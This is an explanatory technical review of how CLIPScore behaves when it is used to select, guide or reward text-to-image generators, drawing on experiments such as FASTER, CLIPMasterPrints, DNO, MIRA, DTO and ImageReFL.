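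A second test measured prompt adherence in more detail, using 1,800 prompts from T2I-CompBench. Selecting by CLIPScore raised accuracy from 0.769 to 0.801 for colours, from 0.519 to 0.572 for shapes and from 0.243 to 0.299 for spatial relations. Selecting by ImageReward gave 0.830, 0.627 and 0.315. ImageReward may have had an unfair advantage on colours and shapes, because both it and the model that graded those categories come from the BLIP family. On spatial relations, which an object detector graded, CLIPScore achieved about three quarters of ImageReward's gain. This is surprising because CLIPScore has so little sensitivity to arrangement. Perhaps it helped mainly by filtering out images missing one of the two objects, since those can't pass a spatial test.

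CLIPScore's accuracy at telling good matches from bad ones depends on the prompt. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, generated 50 images for each of 550 prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and had three people label each image as a good or bad match. They measured how often a good image outscored a bad one for the same prompt, where guessing gives 50%. The rate for CLIP with ViT-B/32 was 72% on prompts that name two objects, 67% on a varied set and 60% on prompts that specify a number of objects. The rates for PickScore were 79%, 75% and 73%.

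This tests the before-and-after comparison more cleanly than studies that pool many prompts, and it suggests that CLIPScore is a usable but weak measure for comparing two images made from one prompt. The team also used each score to choose the best image from batches of 16, 64 and 256. In one of their examples, the image chosen using CLIP looked less realistic as the batch grew.

CLIPScore is still used to select images. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) uses it, along with other scores, to pick images during a search, as a fast measure of how well they match the prompt overall. *EPIC* (2026) argues that such scores reveal little about which requirement of a prompt an image fails or how to correct it, and instead tracks each requirement separately.

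### VQGAN-CLIP and augmented views

Following CLIP's gradient optimises the score more strongly than selection does, and in 2021 many artists used a program that works this way. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. VQGAN is an image generator that turns a grid of vectors into a picture. The program starts from a random picture and adjusts the vectors 400 times to bring CLIP's embedding of the picture closer to its embedding of the prompt. Neither VQGAN nor CLIP needs further training.

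At each step the program makes many altered copies of the picture, called augmentations. It crops, flips, tilts and recolours the copies and adds noise to them, then averages over all of them:

loss(z) = average over k of d(T_k(G(z)), prompt) + α × average of z²

Here G(z) is the image, T_k is the k-th random alteration, and d is the squared angular distance between the two embeddings. The last term pulls z towards zero, which reduces patches of stray texture.

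Crowson and colleagues added augmentations because the gradient from a single view is noisy. Averaging over several views probably also makes CLIP harder to fool. If a faint pattern raised the score only when it lined up exactly with the encoder's grid of patches, most crops and tilts would break that alignment, and the pattern would add little to the average. A cathedral, however, still looks like a cathedral after a small crop. In the paper's sample images, shifting and rotating left less clutter and fewer duplicated objects, changes of perspective made the geometry more consistent, and adding noise separated the foreground from the background.

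People rated how well the images matched their prompts on a scale from 1 to 5, and VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6. The public version of GLIDE averaged 3.3 with CLIP guidance and 2.3 with classifier-free guidance, and minDALL-E, an independent imitation of DALL-E, averaged 2.7. The comparison favoured the other models, because the team showed the best of five images from each of them but a single unselected image from VQGAN-CLIP.

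The GLIDE study and this one tested different things, though their results look like opposites. Crowson and colleagues used only 12 prompts, which they chose themselves, and several asked for an artistic style, such as a charcoal drawing or a child's drawing. OpenAI had declined to give them access to the full GLIDE model, so they used a much smaller one whose training data contained no pictures of people. Raters judged only how well the image matched the prompt, and were told to rate a faithful but ugly image above an attractive one that missed the prompt.

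With the small GLIDE model, raters also preferred CLIP guidance to classifier-free guidance, the reverse of OpenAI's finding. This is probably because a weak generator has learned less about what a prompt means, so CLIP has more to add. A strong generator already makes the easy improvements, so more of what CLIP adds may be its own errors. The study doesn't show how much augmentation contributed, because people rated only the complete method.

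### FASTER and the missing sunglasses

Optimising CLIPScore directly can fail badly with a modern generator, as a recent example shows. *FASTER* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for editing an existing image to raise a reward. For each image, the method trains a small network to make the edit, using gradients from the reward, a penalty for moving away from the original and, optionally, feedback from the generator about how plausible the result is.

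In one test, which aimed to add sunglasses to an image, optimising CLIPScore raised it from 0.223 to 0.356 (as a plain cosine), but no sunglasses appeared. Using a different signal, called the editing term, produced clearly visible sunglasses with a CLIPScore of only 0.271. This method adds noise to the image, and the generator, Stable Diffusion 3, then makes two predictions, one from a description of the original and one from a description with sunglasses. The difference between the predictions shows which way to change the image.

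With the cosine multiplied by 100, CLIPScore rose 4.8 points for the edit that added sunglasses and 13.3 points for the edit that failed to add them, so anyone comparing the two methods by CLIPScore would have chosen the wrong one.

Other examples in the paper suggest why. When the editing term used only lightly noised images, it tended to produce small local artefacts without the requested object, while heavier noise added a clear pair of sunglasses to a picture of a puppy. A diffusion model sets the layout of a picture while the noise is still heavy. CLIPScore's gradient comes from the clean image, where small changes to texture may raise the score more easily than adding a new object.

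The sunglasses are a single example, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often it does. A larger test in the paper used CLIPScore as the reward for 300 edits to photographs of faces. FASTER reached an average of 0.354, while six other methods scored between 0.209 and 0.265. It also had the best ImageReward of the seven, which suggests that many edits worked, but its HPSv2 score was the second lowest. FASTER's average CLIPScore is almost the same as the score of the image with the missing sunglasses. The requests differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a score at that level can't confirm that the edits succeeded.

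In the same paper, CLIPScore was a better check when it was not the target. Zhou and colleagues optimised ImageReward on three image-prompt pairs, varying the strength of the reward and the number of optimisation rounds. At moderate strengths, ImageReward rose while CLIPScore, HPSv2 and the Aesthetic Score recovered or stayed high in later rounds. At the greatest strength, ImageReward gained little more, and the other three scores got worse over the rounds. The drop in CLIPScore was a sensible warning, though the evidence comes from only three pairs and one run per setting.

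### Images built to fool CLIP

Optimising pixels without a generator shows how far the score can separate from the content. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image that would match many texts at once. Their program raised the lowest of the image's similarities to a list of texts:

score to maximise = the smallest cos(image, text_k) over all k

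Using the minimum instead of the average stops the program from matching a few texts very well and neglecting the rest. The texts were the titles and painters of ten famous artworks, including the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*.

The real paintings had cosines between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. After 1,000 steps from a random start, the program produced an unrecognisable image with a cosine of 0.54 or 0.55 for all ten titles. A second version began with an ordinary picture and could change each colour value by at most 15 out of 255. The resulting image still looked much like a picture and scored between 0.45 and 0.49.

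A third version worked without gradients or any access to CLIP's weights. It searched among the images that Stable Diffusion's decoder can produce, and for most titles the image it found scored about as high as the best-matching real painting. This version is the most relevant to reward-optimised images, because many of them pass through the same kind of decoder. The decoder weakened the attack but did not prevent it. However, the search did not use the denoising process, which would restrict the images further.

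The effect also spread to texts that the program had not targeted. The team made an image to match 25 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The image outscored 99.9% of the real photographs for those categories and 87% for the other 975 categories.

Freiberger and colleagues trace the weakness to the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings. Even a well-matched photograph reaches a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its text, so images unlike any photograph can score much higher. When they shifted the two groups of embeddings closer together, the existing image outscored only 3.2% of real photographs in its target categories, but a new image optimised against the shifted model outscored 63%. BLIP and SigLIP, two other models that match images with texts, were also vulnerable, so switching to one of them would not be a safe fix.

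These images suggest two tests. The first is to check for unusually high CLIPScores, which deserve as much suspicion as low ones because an image that matches its prompt rarely scores far above the usual range for that prompt. The second is to rescore an optimised image after small crops, since covering or cropping part of a master print weakens its effect. A large drop would be a bad sign, but an image optimised through augmented views, as in VQGAN-CLIP, might pass without matching its prompt.

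### CLIP as the training reward

Training a generator on CLIPScore changes every image it makes afterwards. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with several rewards, including CLIP. In their sample images, too much training on any of the existing rewards worsened both picture quality and the match to the prompt. The images had the familiar errors of missing objects, extra objects and wrong numbers of objects.

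The team also used each reward to decide which version of its model to keep, choosing the earliest one at which the greatest number of images outscored those from the original model. As Kim and colleagues point out, a better reward therefore improves both the training and the choice of when to stop. By the same logic, a flawed reward harms both, because its scores can't show when its own errors have come to dominate the results.

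Their remedy, TextNorm, asks whether an image fits its prompt better than it fits similar but wrong prompts. For "two dogs", the wrong prompts might be "three dogs" and "three cats". A language model can write them for more complicated requests. If r(x, y) is the reward for prompt x and image y, the calibrated reward is

exp(r(x₀, y)/T) / [exp(r(x₀, y)/T) + Σ_j exp(r(x_j, y)/T)]

where x₀ is the true prompt, the x_j are the wrong ones and T is a constant. An example with invented rewards and T = 0.1 shows the effect.

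| Image | "two dogs" | "three dogs" | "three cats" | Calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows two dogs | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.73 |
| Shows three dogs | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The plain reward is higher for the wrong image, 1.2 to 1.0, perhaps because its dogs are easier to recognise. The calibrated reward is higher for the right image, because the wrong one shows three dogs and fits "three dogs" even better than it fits the prompt.

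Kim and colleagues built the calibrated reward, TextNorm, from ImageReward and PickScore, which were already better than CLIP. When people compared images for match to the prompt, they preferred those from the model fine-tuned with TextNorm about twice as often as those from the original model or from models trained on either reward alone. The advantage was larger with reinforcement learning, but image quality suffered.

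Much of the improvement seems to come from combining two rewards. PickScore alone scored good images above bad ones 76.4% of the time. Adding contrasting prompts raised this rate to 78.0%, and adding the second reward raised it to 82.2%. Contrasting prompts chosen at random lowered it to 64.1%.

The same calculation could make CLIPScore harder to exploit, though Kim and colleagues didn't test this. A master print that scores 0.54 or 0.55 for all ten paintings would get a calibrated score of about 0.1 for each, while a real *Mona Lisa* would score close to 1 for its own title. Optimising for the calibrated score could presumably expose new weaknesses, so it would be most useful as a check that isn't part of the reward.

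### CLIP as one term of a reward

Developers now more often combine CLIP with other rewards. In *DanceGRPO*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that generators trained only on HPS-v2.1, a preference scorer, tended to produce unnatural, "oily" images, so they added CLIP score, which kept the images more realistic.

Their training method, GRPO, generates a group of images for each prompt and compares each image with its group. For every reward it computes

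advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

and adds the advantages together. Dividing by the standard deviation lets rewards on different scales contribute equally. Training then makes the denoising choices behind high-advantage images more likely.

The table shows the effect on two generators. The GenEval benchmark uses object detection to check for the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions.

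| Generator | Reward | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.421 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPS-v2.1 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.521 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.522 |
| FLUX | None | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| FLUX | HPS-v2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| FLUX | HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

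When HPS-v2.1 was the only reward, CLIP score was still a held-out metric, and it worked well, moving in the same direction as GenEval on both models. On FLUX, CLIP score fell from 0.405 to 0.376 and GenEval fell from 0.659 to 0.561. On Stable Diffusion, both rose.

CLIP score rose on both generators once it was part of the reward, as expected. On FLUX, GenEval also rose, to above the original model's level, confirming the improvement. On Stable Diffusion, adding CLIP to the reward raised CLIP score by another 0.015 but GenEval by only 0.001. Judged by CLIP score alone, prompt adherence would have appeared to improve in both cases.

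Part of the benefit on FLUX might come from weakening HPS-v2.1's influence, since its score dropped from 0.372 to 0.343 when CLIP was added. But weakening HPS-v2.1 alone would more likely have left GenEval between the two earlier results than above both, so CLIP probably contributed something. A run with weaker HPS-v2.1 and no CLIP would be a fairer comparison.

*Semantic-First* (Wang, 2026) shows that including CLIP in the reward doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its content. Wang trained FLUX.1-dev to give a scene a requested mood without changing what it shows. Half of the reward was the predicted accuracy of the mood and half was CLIP similarity. The training versions differed in which of the 25 denoising steps introduced randomness and which steps the training adjusted.

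Wang checked the images' content with the question-answering metric TIFA and two human evaluations. Annotators examined 150 images per method for a missing or replaced main subject, and 30 participants rated from 1 to 5 how well the images kept the requested content. CLIPScore here is the cosine similarity multiplied by 100.

| Training | CLIPScore | TIFA | Main subject lost | Human rating of content |
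|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 29.27 | 80.49 | 16.7% | 3.95 |
| All steps | 27.34 | 79.75 | 26.7% | 3.02 |
| Early steps | 26.41 | 76.91 | 30.0% | 3.33 |
| Moving window | 28.22 | 78.53 | 20.0% | 3.61 |
| Late steps | 29.51 | 82.34 | 2.7% | 4.29 |

All four trained versions were trained on the same reward, yet the share of images that lost their subject ranged from 2.7% to 30%. Three of them ended with a lower CLIPScore than the untrained model, even though CLIPScore was part of the reward. Presumably the mood reward was easier to raise by changing the scene, as when a traveller was added to the foreground of a starry mountain landscape. Training only the late steps helped because the layout was already set by then.

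CLIPScore ranks the five rows in the same order as the count of lost subjects, so it was still useful even though it made up half of the reward. But it rose by only 0.24 points when late-step training cut lost subjects from the untrained model's 16.7% to 2.7%, one of the largest improvements in any of these experiments. A rise that small would mean little without the other evidence.

### Why a reward can't check itself

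Suppose the reward is r = h + λs, where h is some other reward, s is CLIPScore and λ is its weight. As before, CLIPScore consists of true adherence a and an error f. The covariance between the error and the reward, which decides how much selection inflates the score, is then

Cov(f, r) = Cov(f, h) + λ × (Cov(f, a) + Var(f))

The term λ × Var(f) is always positive. Even if CLIPScore's errors have nothing to do with h or with true adherence, putting the score into the reward favours images that CLIP overrates. If, in addition, h is unrelated to adherence, the share of the rise in CLIPScore that is pure error is

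Var(f) / (Var(a) + Var(f))

If errors vary as much between images as adherence does, half of the rise in CLIPScore is error and the other half is a real gain in adherence. The share of error is smaller if h also favours adherence, and larger if h works against adherence but CLIPScore still rises. Including CLIP in a reward can therefore improve the images while making CLIPScore a worse measure of how much they improved. The formula describes mild selection from ordinary images. Stronger optimisation can do worse, as it did with the missing sunglasses and the master prints.

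Wang's results for mood are a direct example of inflated reward scores for the method that optimised the reward hardest. Errors measured with the models that supplied the mood reward were smallest after training on early steps or on all steps, but errors measured with Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model not used in training, were smallest after late-step training. Wang suggests that training on all steps had more opportunity to exploit the reward models. Human ratings of mood were 4.22 for all steps and 4.13 for late steps, too close to separate, so people did not see the advantage measured with the reward models.

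Scoring with a different CLIP encoder only partly solves the problem, since GLIDE's comparison used one and still ranked the two guidance methods in the wrong order. Object detection, questions about the image and human ratings are better checks once CLIP is in the reward. A fall in CLIPScore is still informative, because if the score drops even though training is pushing it up, as it did in three of Wang's four training runs, the images have probably lost something the prompt asked for.

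## Experiments that optimise another reward and watch CLIPScore

When researchers leave CLIPScore out of the reward, optimisation doesn't directly raise it, so changes in the score are better evidence about the images. These experiments are most useful when researchers also have people, or a model unrelated to CLIP, judge whether the images still match their prompts. Few do this, so much of the evidence has to come from comparing CLIPScore with other automatic scores.

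### A black duck that turns white

*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* describes a test in which researchers prompted Stable Diffusion v1.5 for a black animal and used DNO to raise the image's brightness, measured as its average pixel value. For the prompt "black duck", 50 steps of optimisation produced a white duck. The researchers also ran the reverse test, with prompts for white animals and a reward for darkness. They tracked how well the images matched their prompts using CLIP score and an image-text matching score from a multimodal language model, averaging each curve over 1,000 random seeds.

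The researchers traced the failure to the noise. A diffusion model learns from random Gaussian noise, and optimisation can turn that noise into something that chance would almost never produce. To detect this, they cut the noise into m short pieces of k numbers each and took the average of the pieces. In real Gaussian noise this average is close to zero. If its length is M, the probability of an average at least that long is no more than about

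p = 2 × exp(−m × M² / (2k))

with values above 1 counted as 1. A second formula does the same for correlations within the pieces. The regularised version of DNO adds the logarithms of both probabilities to the reward, averaged over random reorderings of the noise, so that improbable noise costs the optimiser something.

With this penalty, brightness and darkness rose a little more slowly, but CLIP score and the matching score both stayed higher throughout. The probability of the noise moved in the same direction as the two scores. This supports the scores because the probability is calculated from the noise alone, without an image encoder.

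This test is easy to interpret because the prompt and reward conflict, and anyone can see whether the duck is still black. The task also has a proper solution, a black animal against a white background, which the regularised version sometimes found. So when the animal changes colour, the optimiser has raised the reward by violating the prompt, even though it could have satisfied both.

The same contradiction makes the test easy for CLIPScore, because the reward works directly against one of the only two words that matter in the prompt. Brightening the whole picture removes all the black, so CLIP can detect the mismatch without linking the colour to a particular object, which it often fails to do. A white duck on a black pond would be a harder case, because "black" would still match something in the picture.

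CLIP score might also fall because a bright picture fits the word "black" less well, whatever colour the duck is. Comparing equally bright images would rule this out. The researchers compared two such pairs, each with one regularised and one unregularised image, and the animal's colour was closer to the prompt in the regularised images. They didn't report CLIP scores at equal brightness or count how many animals changed colour, so the test shows that the score moves in the right direction but not how many failures it detects.

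For the Aesthetic Score, the same researchers used HPS and PickScore as held-out metrics instead of CLIP score. Regularisation kept both from falling but had a smaller effect than in the brightness test, where the noise became improbable much faster. A reward for beauty doesn't contradict the prompt, so failures are less frequent and harder to see.

### Penalising drift in the images

Zhai and colleagues argued that controlling the noise is not enough, because a tiny change in noise can produce a very different picture. Their proof uses a toy process that multiplies its input by a constant at each step. The larger the constant, the more the results from two nearly identical inputs can differ. This shows that no limit on noise is safe for every model, though it doesn't show how much Stable Diffusion amplifies small changes. More convincingly, the version of DNO they compared against already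 included the noise penalty, and in many of their examples its images still stopped matching the prompt.

Their method, MIRA, penalises drift in the images themselves. It minimises

loss = −r + β × D

where r is the reward, D estimates how far the images have drifted from those of the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Calculating the true drift is impractical. MIRA instead uses the model's scores, which are its estimates of how to change a half-finished image to make it more likely:

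D = sum over steps of σ_t² × ( ‖s(x_t | z₀)‖² − ‖s(x_t | z)‖² )

Here z₀ is the original noise, z is the optimised noise, s is the score and σ_t² is the noise variance at step t.

In tests on 45 animal prompts, D stayed near zero for MIRA and grew steadily for DNO. This is weak evidence that MIRA's images changed less, because D is the quantity that MIRA keeps small. D also compares only the lengths of the scores, so two scores of equal length that point in different directions add nothing to it.

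The experiment on β is more informative about CLIPScore. Zhai and colleagues rewarded darkness, ran each setting with five random seeds and measured CLIPScore with ViT-L/14. A larger β gave a higher CLIPScore and a lower reward, as did stopping early. The optimiser hacked the reward when β was small and barely improved it when β was very large.

This is good evidence that CLIPScore responds to the strength of optimisation, since the prompts, the generator and the reward all stayed the same. The reward is computed directly from the pixels, so it shares no encoder with CLIPScore. However, a larger β also keeps the images closer to ordinary ones in every respect. The experiment therefore can't separate a loss of the requested animal from a general drift towards strange, dark pictures, and either might affect CLIPScore.

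### CLIPScores after optimising for beauty

Zhai and colleagues also compared eight methods on the animal prompts with the Aesthetic Score as the reward. Three of them (DDPO, D3PO and Diffusion-DPO) fine-tune the model. InitNO and DyMO steer the generation of each image, partly through the generator's internal links between words and regions of the picture. GPT-4o, the judge in the last two columns, chose between two images for the same prompt.

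| Method | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | Judge prefers MIRA to this method | Judge prefers this method to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNO | 9.04 | 22.96 | 80.0% | 42.2% |
| D3PO | 6.03 | 23.30 | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| Best-of-50 | 6.11 | 24.07 | 62.0% | 55.6% |
| InitNO | 5.26 | 24.56 | 61.1% | – |
| DDPO | 5.62 | 24.90 | 60.0% | 51.1% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 5.93 | 25.34 | 62.2% | 48.9% |
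| DyMO | 5.72 | 25.40 | 53.9% | – |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 25.96 | – | 60.0% |

DNO has by far the highest reward and the lowest CLIPScore, which is the pattern the check should show. But all eight CLIPScores lie within about three points of each other, and differences in prompt adherence don't easily explain the order of the other scores.

D3PO's CLIPScore was only 0.34 points above DNO's, even though D3PO raised the Aesthetic Score from the original model's 5.37 to 6.03 and DNO raised it to 9.04. If CLIPScore measured the damage done by optimising the reward, the two methods' CLIPScores should differ much more. With only 45 prompts, a difference of 0.34 could easily be chance. D3PO may also have harmed prompt adherence for reasons unrelated to how high the reward went, but the judge rated its images about as good as the original model's.

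Best-of-50's CLIPScore is even more awkward, because the method only picks among the original model's ordinary images, yet it scores 1.9 points below MIRA and only 1.1 above DNO. InitNO's result is also odd, since the method is meant to make images follow their prompts more closely, but four others scored higher. A prompt for a single animal may leave it little to improve.

The table leaves out the original model's CLIPScore, so readers can't tell whether MIRA preserved or improved prompt adherence, or how much of it DNO lost.

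In the experiment by Ma and colleagues on FLUX.1-dev, selecting images by Aesthetic Score lowered CLIPScore by about 3%. If best-of-50 had the same effect here, the original model would score about 24.8, so DNO would have lost a little under two points and MIRA would have gained about one. This estimate is rough because the generator, prompts and number of candidates all differ, but it suggests that the three-point gap between DNO and MIRA probably overstates DNO's loss.

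Scoring each animal's images against another animal's prompt, such as pictures of horses against the prompt for a fly, would also help by showing how low CLIPScore goes when the requested animal is missing. If these mismatched pairs scored around 18, DNO's 22.96 would suggest that most of its images still contained the requested animal, while a mismatched score of around 22 would suggest that most didn't.

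Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The table of CLIPScores gives best-of-50 an Aesthetic Score of 6.044, but a longer table of rewards gives 6.111 and lists 6.044 for best-of-30. InitNO has 5.720 in the CLIPScore table, which is also DyMO's value, and 5.259 in the longer table. These look like copying mistakes. The table above uses the longer table's values for both best-of-50 and InitNO. The mistakes don't affect the comparison between DNO and MIRA, but the CLIPScore listed for best-of-50 may belong to best-of-30.

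### How a shared encoder could lower the score

Zhai and colleagues presumably also used ViT-L/14, the Aesthetic Score's encoder, to compute the CLIPScores in the table. If so, the two scores could share errors, and raising the Aesthetic Score might lower CLIPScore for a simple geometric reason.

The Aesthetic Score depends on the direction of the image vector v, so an optimiser can raise it only by turning v. Suppose it turns v by an angle θ towards a new direction u, at right angles to v. The cosine with the prompt's vector c becomes

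cos(c, v_new) = cos θ × cos(c, v) + sin θ × cos(c, u)

If u is unrelated to the prompt, the last term is zero and the cosine is multiplied by cos θ. A turn of 23 degrees would then lower a CLIPScore of 25 to 23, even if the animal were still plainly visible.

Optimisation could also raise CLIPScore if the aesthetic direction in the embedding space happened to align with the prompt. Scoring each optimised image against all 45 animal names would help test whether it still matches its prompt. Shrinking every cosine by the same factor doesn't change their order, so if "fly" still ranks first for the picture of a fly, the image probably still shows a fly. Using an encoder from a different family would be a further safeguard.

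### What the judge and the human raters compared

Zhai and colleagues warn that their CLIPScores "should not be considered in a vacuum" and treat win rates as the more complete measure. The two measures mostly agree. Across the seven methods, the further a method's CLIPScore falls below MIRA's, the more often the judge tends to prefer MIRA (rank correlation 0.79).

The reward itself predicts the judge's choices almost as well as CLIPScore does. If we rank the same seven methods by Aesthetic Score and assume that the highest score means the worst images, the ranking has a correlation of 0.75 with the judge's choices. Seven methods are too few to show which is the better predictor. CLIPScore may have added little here to the suspicion that a very high reward is a bad sign.

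The judge's choices also depend on more than prompt adherence. Its instructions are to choose the image that best satisfies the reward without compromising the prompt, with lesser preferences for qualities such as soft lighting, natural colours, realistic textures and a dynamic composition. An image could therefore lose because it looks oversharpened, even if it shows the right animal.

When the reward was darkness, DNO's images sometimes lost their subject almost completely, but the judge still preferred DNO to the original model in 67% of comparisons. The original model's ordinary pictures don't satisfy a request for darkness, so they can lose to dark pictures that follow the prompt badly. With the Aesthetic Score as the reward, DNO beat the original model on 19 of 45 prompts, which is slightly less than half and well within the range of chance. Its 80% loss rate against MIRA therefore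 doesn't mean that most of its pictures had stopped matching their prompts.

People also preferred MIRA to DNO. In a study with 100 volunteers and images optimised for the Aesthetic Score, MIRA won 80.3% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. Volunteers chose the image they would rather receive, using their own balance between faithfulness to the prompt and beauty, so the human result also mixes adherence with appearance. It confirms that people disliked the images with the lowest CLIPScore, but nobody rated D3PO or best-of-50, whose scores are the hardest to explain.

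Two further studies used HPSv2 as the reward with stronger generators. MIRA's lead over DNO shrank on SDXL, where it won 55.8% of comparisons. On SDXL-Turbo, it won 63.4% of comparisons with ReNO, another noise optimisation method. Zhai and colleagues don't give CLIPScores for these images, so we can't check whether a smaller human preference comes with a smaller gap in CLIPScore.

The last piece of evidence is CMMD, a distance between two sets of images. It compares the average similarity of images within each set with the average similarity between the sets:

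CMMD = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

Here x and y are embeddings of images from the two sets, and k is close to 1 for similar embeddings and close to 0 for very different ones. Measured against 900 images from the original model, DNO's images had a CMMD of 0.281 and MIRA's had 0.063, so DNO's had clearly moved further from the original model's images.

CMMD uses CLIP embeddings, though Zhai and colleagues don't say which version of CLIP they used. The reward and CLIPScore depend on CLIP image vectors too, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measures would be. CMMD also ignores the prompts. It would hardly change if a generator drew cows when asked for horses and horses when asked for cows. The human study and the GPT-4o judge are the only evidence without a known link to CLIP.

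### High beauty scores with the prompt intact

Images can have a high Aesthetic Score and still match their prompts. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* introduced DAV, which alternates between searching for varied high-reward images and training the generator to produce images like them. The researchers tested it on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with 40 animal prompts and three random seeds, and tracked CLIPScore and ImageReward.

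During training, measures of prompt alignment dropped sharply for the older fine-tuning methods but stayed high for DAV. The table gives the final ImageReward. For DDPO and DRaFT (which follows the reward's gradient through the denoising steps), this score comes from the last version of the model before severe over-optimisation.

| Method | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.40 | 0.90 |
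| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 |
| DAV with extra search at generation | 9.18 | 0.91 |

The last row's Aesthetic Score of 9.18 is slightly above DNO's 9.04, but its ImageReward is about the same as the original model's. A very high reward therefore doesn't prove failure. A held-out metric can distinguish DAV from DRaFT, which scored lower on both measures, in a way that the reward alone can't.

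ImageReward doesn't use CLIP's image encoder, so it is a better check on this reward than CLIPScore is, though it can still make mistakes. The results for DDPO varied a great deal between seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.01. The main comparison has no human ratings to show whether people would have agreed that DAV kept the animals intact.

### When CLIPScore rises with the reward

Optimising a reward that depends on the prompt can improve how well the image matches the prompt. In *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) optimised HPSv2 and recorded CLIPScore, VQAScore and ImageReward. Their method, DTO, directly adjusts the generator's noise predictions at each step, then pulls the early ones back towards what the generator would have predicted, to keep the image plausible.

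The table covers Stable Diffusion v1.5 on 400 prompts from the HPDv2 collection and, unlike the results from Zhai and colleagues, includes the original model. ReNeg optimises a vector that represents what the image should avoid, and DATE optimises the vector that represents the prompt.

| Method | HPSv2 (the reward) | CLIPScore | VQAScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.48 | 28.98 | 70.36 | 0.015 |
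| Best-of-10 | 27.48 | 30.21 | 76.92 | 0.565 |
| DNO | 33.70 | 30.21 | 76.66 | 0.591 |
| ReNeg | 29.07 | 26.64 | 66.68 | 0.173 |
| DATE | 29.19 | 28.47 | 72.54 | 0.339 |
| DTO | 40.75 | 30.51 | 79.20 | 0.702 |

DNO raised CLIPScore by 1.2 points when the reward was HPSv2, although it had the lowest score of all when the reward was the Aesthetic Score. The papers used different settings, but the choice of reward most likely explains the difference. HPSv2 gives higher scores to images that fit the prompt, so optimising it favours keeping the content. Some of the rise in CLIPScore could come from errors it shares with HPSv2, since both are based on CLIP. But VQAScore and ImageReward also rose, which makes a real improvement more likely.

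Most of the CLIPScore improvement came from best-of-10, which raised CLIPScore by 1.2 and HPSv2 by 4 points. DTO raised HPSv2 by another 13 points but CLIPScore by only 0.3. On SDXL, a stronger generator, the reward ranged from 30.9 for best-of-10 to 43.0 for DTO, while CLIPScore stayed between 31.04 and 31.09 for all three optimised versions. Once an image shows what its prompt describes, raising the reward further seems to have little effect on CLIPScore.

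CLIPScore can also stay flat when images differ in ways that matter. Zhang and colleagues show SDXL images for a prompt that begins "Inside the camp, a fire crackles". Best-of-10 and DNO produced attractive images that got "inside the camp" wrong, while DTO followed it. Zhang and colleagues chose this one example to illustrate their method, but CLIPScore often misses this type of error.

ReNeg's result is the clearest sign that optimising another reward can weaken the match between image and prompt. Its reward rose by 5.6 points, but CLIPScore fell by 2.3 and VQAScore by 3.7. ImageReward also rose, so a researcher tracking only preference scorers would have missed the problem. DATE's result is less clear, because CLIPScore fell by 0.5 while VQAScore rose by 2.2. The two scores may disagree because richer detail can lower CLIPScore's cosine similarity without any loss of content, as Ba and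 colleagues argue.

Such disagreements were rare. Zhang and colleagues tested three generators on two sets of prompts, and CLIPScore and VQAScore moved in the same direction in 19 of the 20 comparisons between an optimised version and the original model, including both for ReNeg. Some of the changes were tiny, and VQAScore often uses a CLIP image encoder too. Even so, VQAScore matches human judgements much better than CLIPScore does, so the result gives some support for using CLIPScore to judge the direction of a change.

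Zhang and colleagues also asked two annotators to rate 50 images per method from 1 to 5. DTO got the highest ratings, in line with the automatic scores. The annotators gave one rating for visual quality and prompt match combined, so the study can't confirm that the higher CLIPScore reflected a better match.

When the team removed the step that pulls predictions back towards the generator's own, the reward rose further and the other metrics got worse. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern, with a falling CLIPScore, at the highest reward strength in their three test cases. So even a reward that depends on the prompt can damage the images if it is optimised too strongly.

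### People voting on the match to the text

Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct human evidence in *ImageReFL*, where they asked people to judge how well images matched the text separately from how beautiful they were. They started from ReFL, which fine-tunes a generator by following the reward's gradient through a single late denoising step. Models trained this way tended to repeat similar faces and the same patches of light across images.

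ImageReFL uses the original model for most of the denoising and the tuned model only for the last steps. To train the tuned model for those steps, the method adds noise to real photographs and optimises the model to denoise them into images that earn a high reward. The original model has already determined the layout when the tuned model takes over, so the reward has less influence on what the image shows.

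Sorokin and colleagues trained two generators with each of two preference scorers as the reward. To measure CLIPScore, they generated five images for each of 400 prompts. In a separate study, 20 participants compared two rows of images for the same prompt and chose the row that matched it better.

| Generator and reward | CLIPScore with ReFL | CLIPScore with ImageReFL | Preference for ImageReFL on match to the text |
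|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, HPSv2.1 | 29.81 | 30.37 | 51.8% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, PickScore | 28.98 | 30.39 | 56.5% |
| SDXL, HPSv2.1 | 31.96 | 33.59 | 70.7% |
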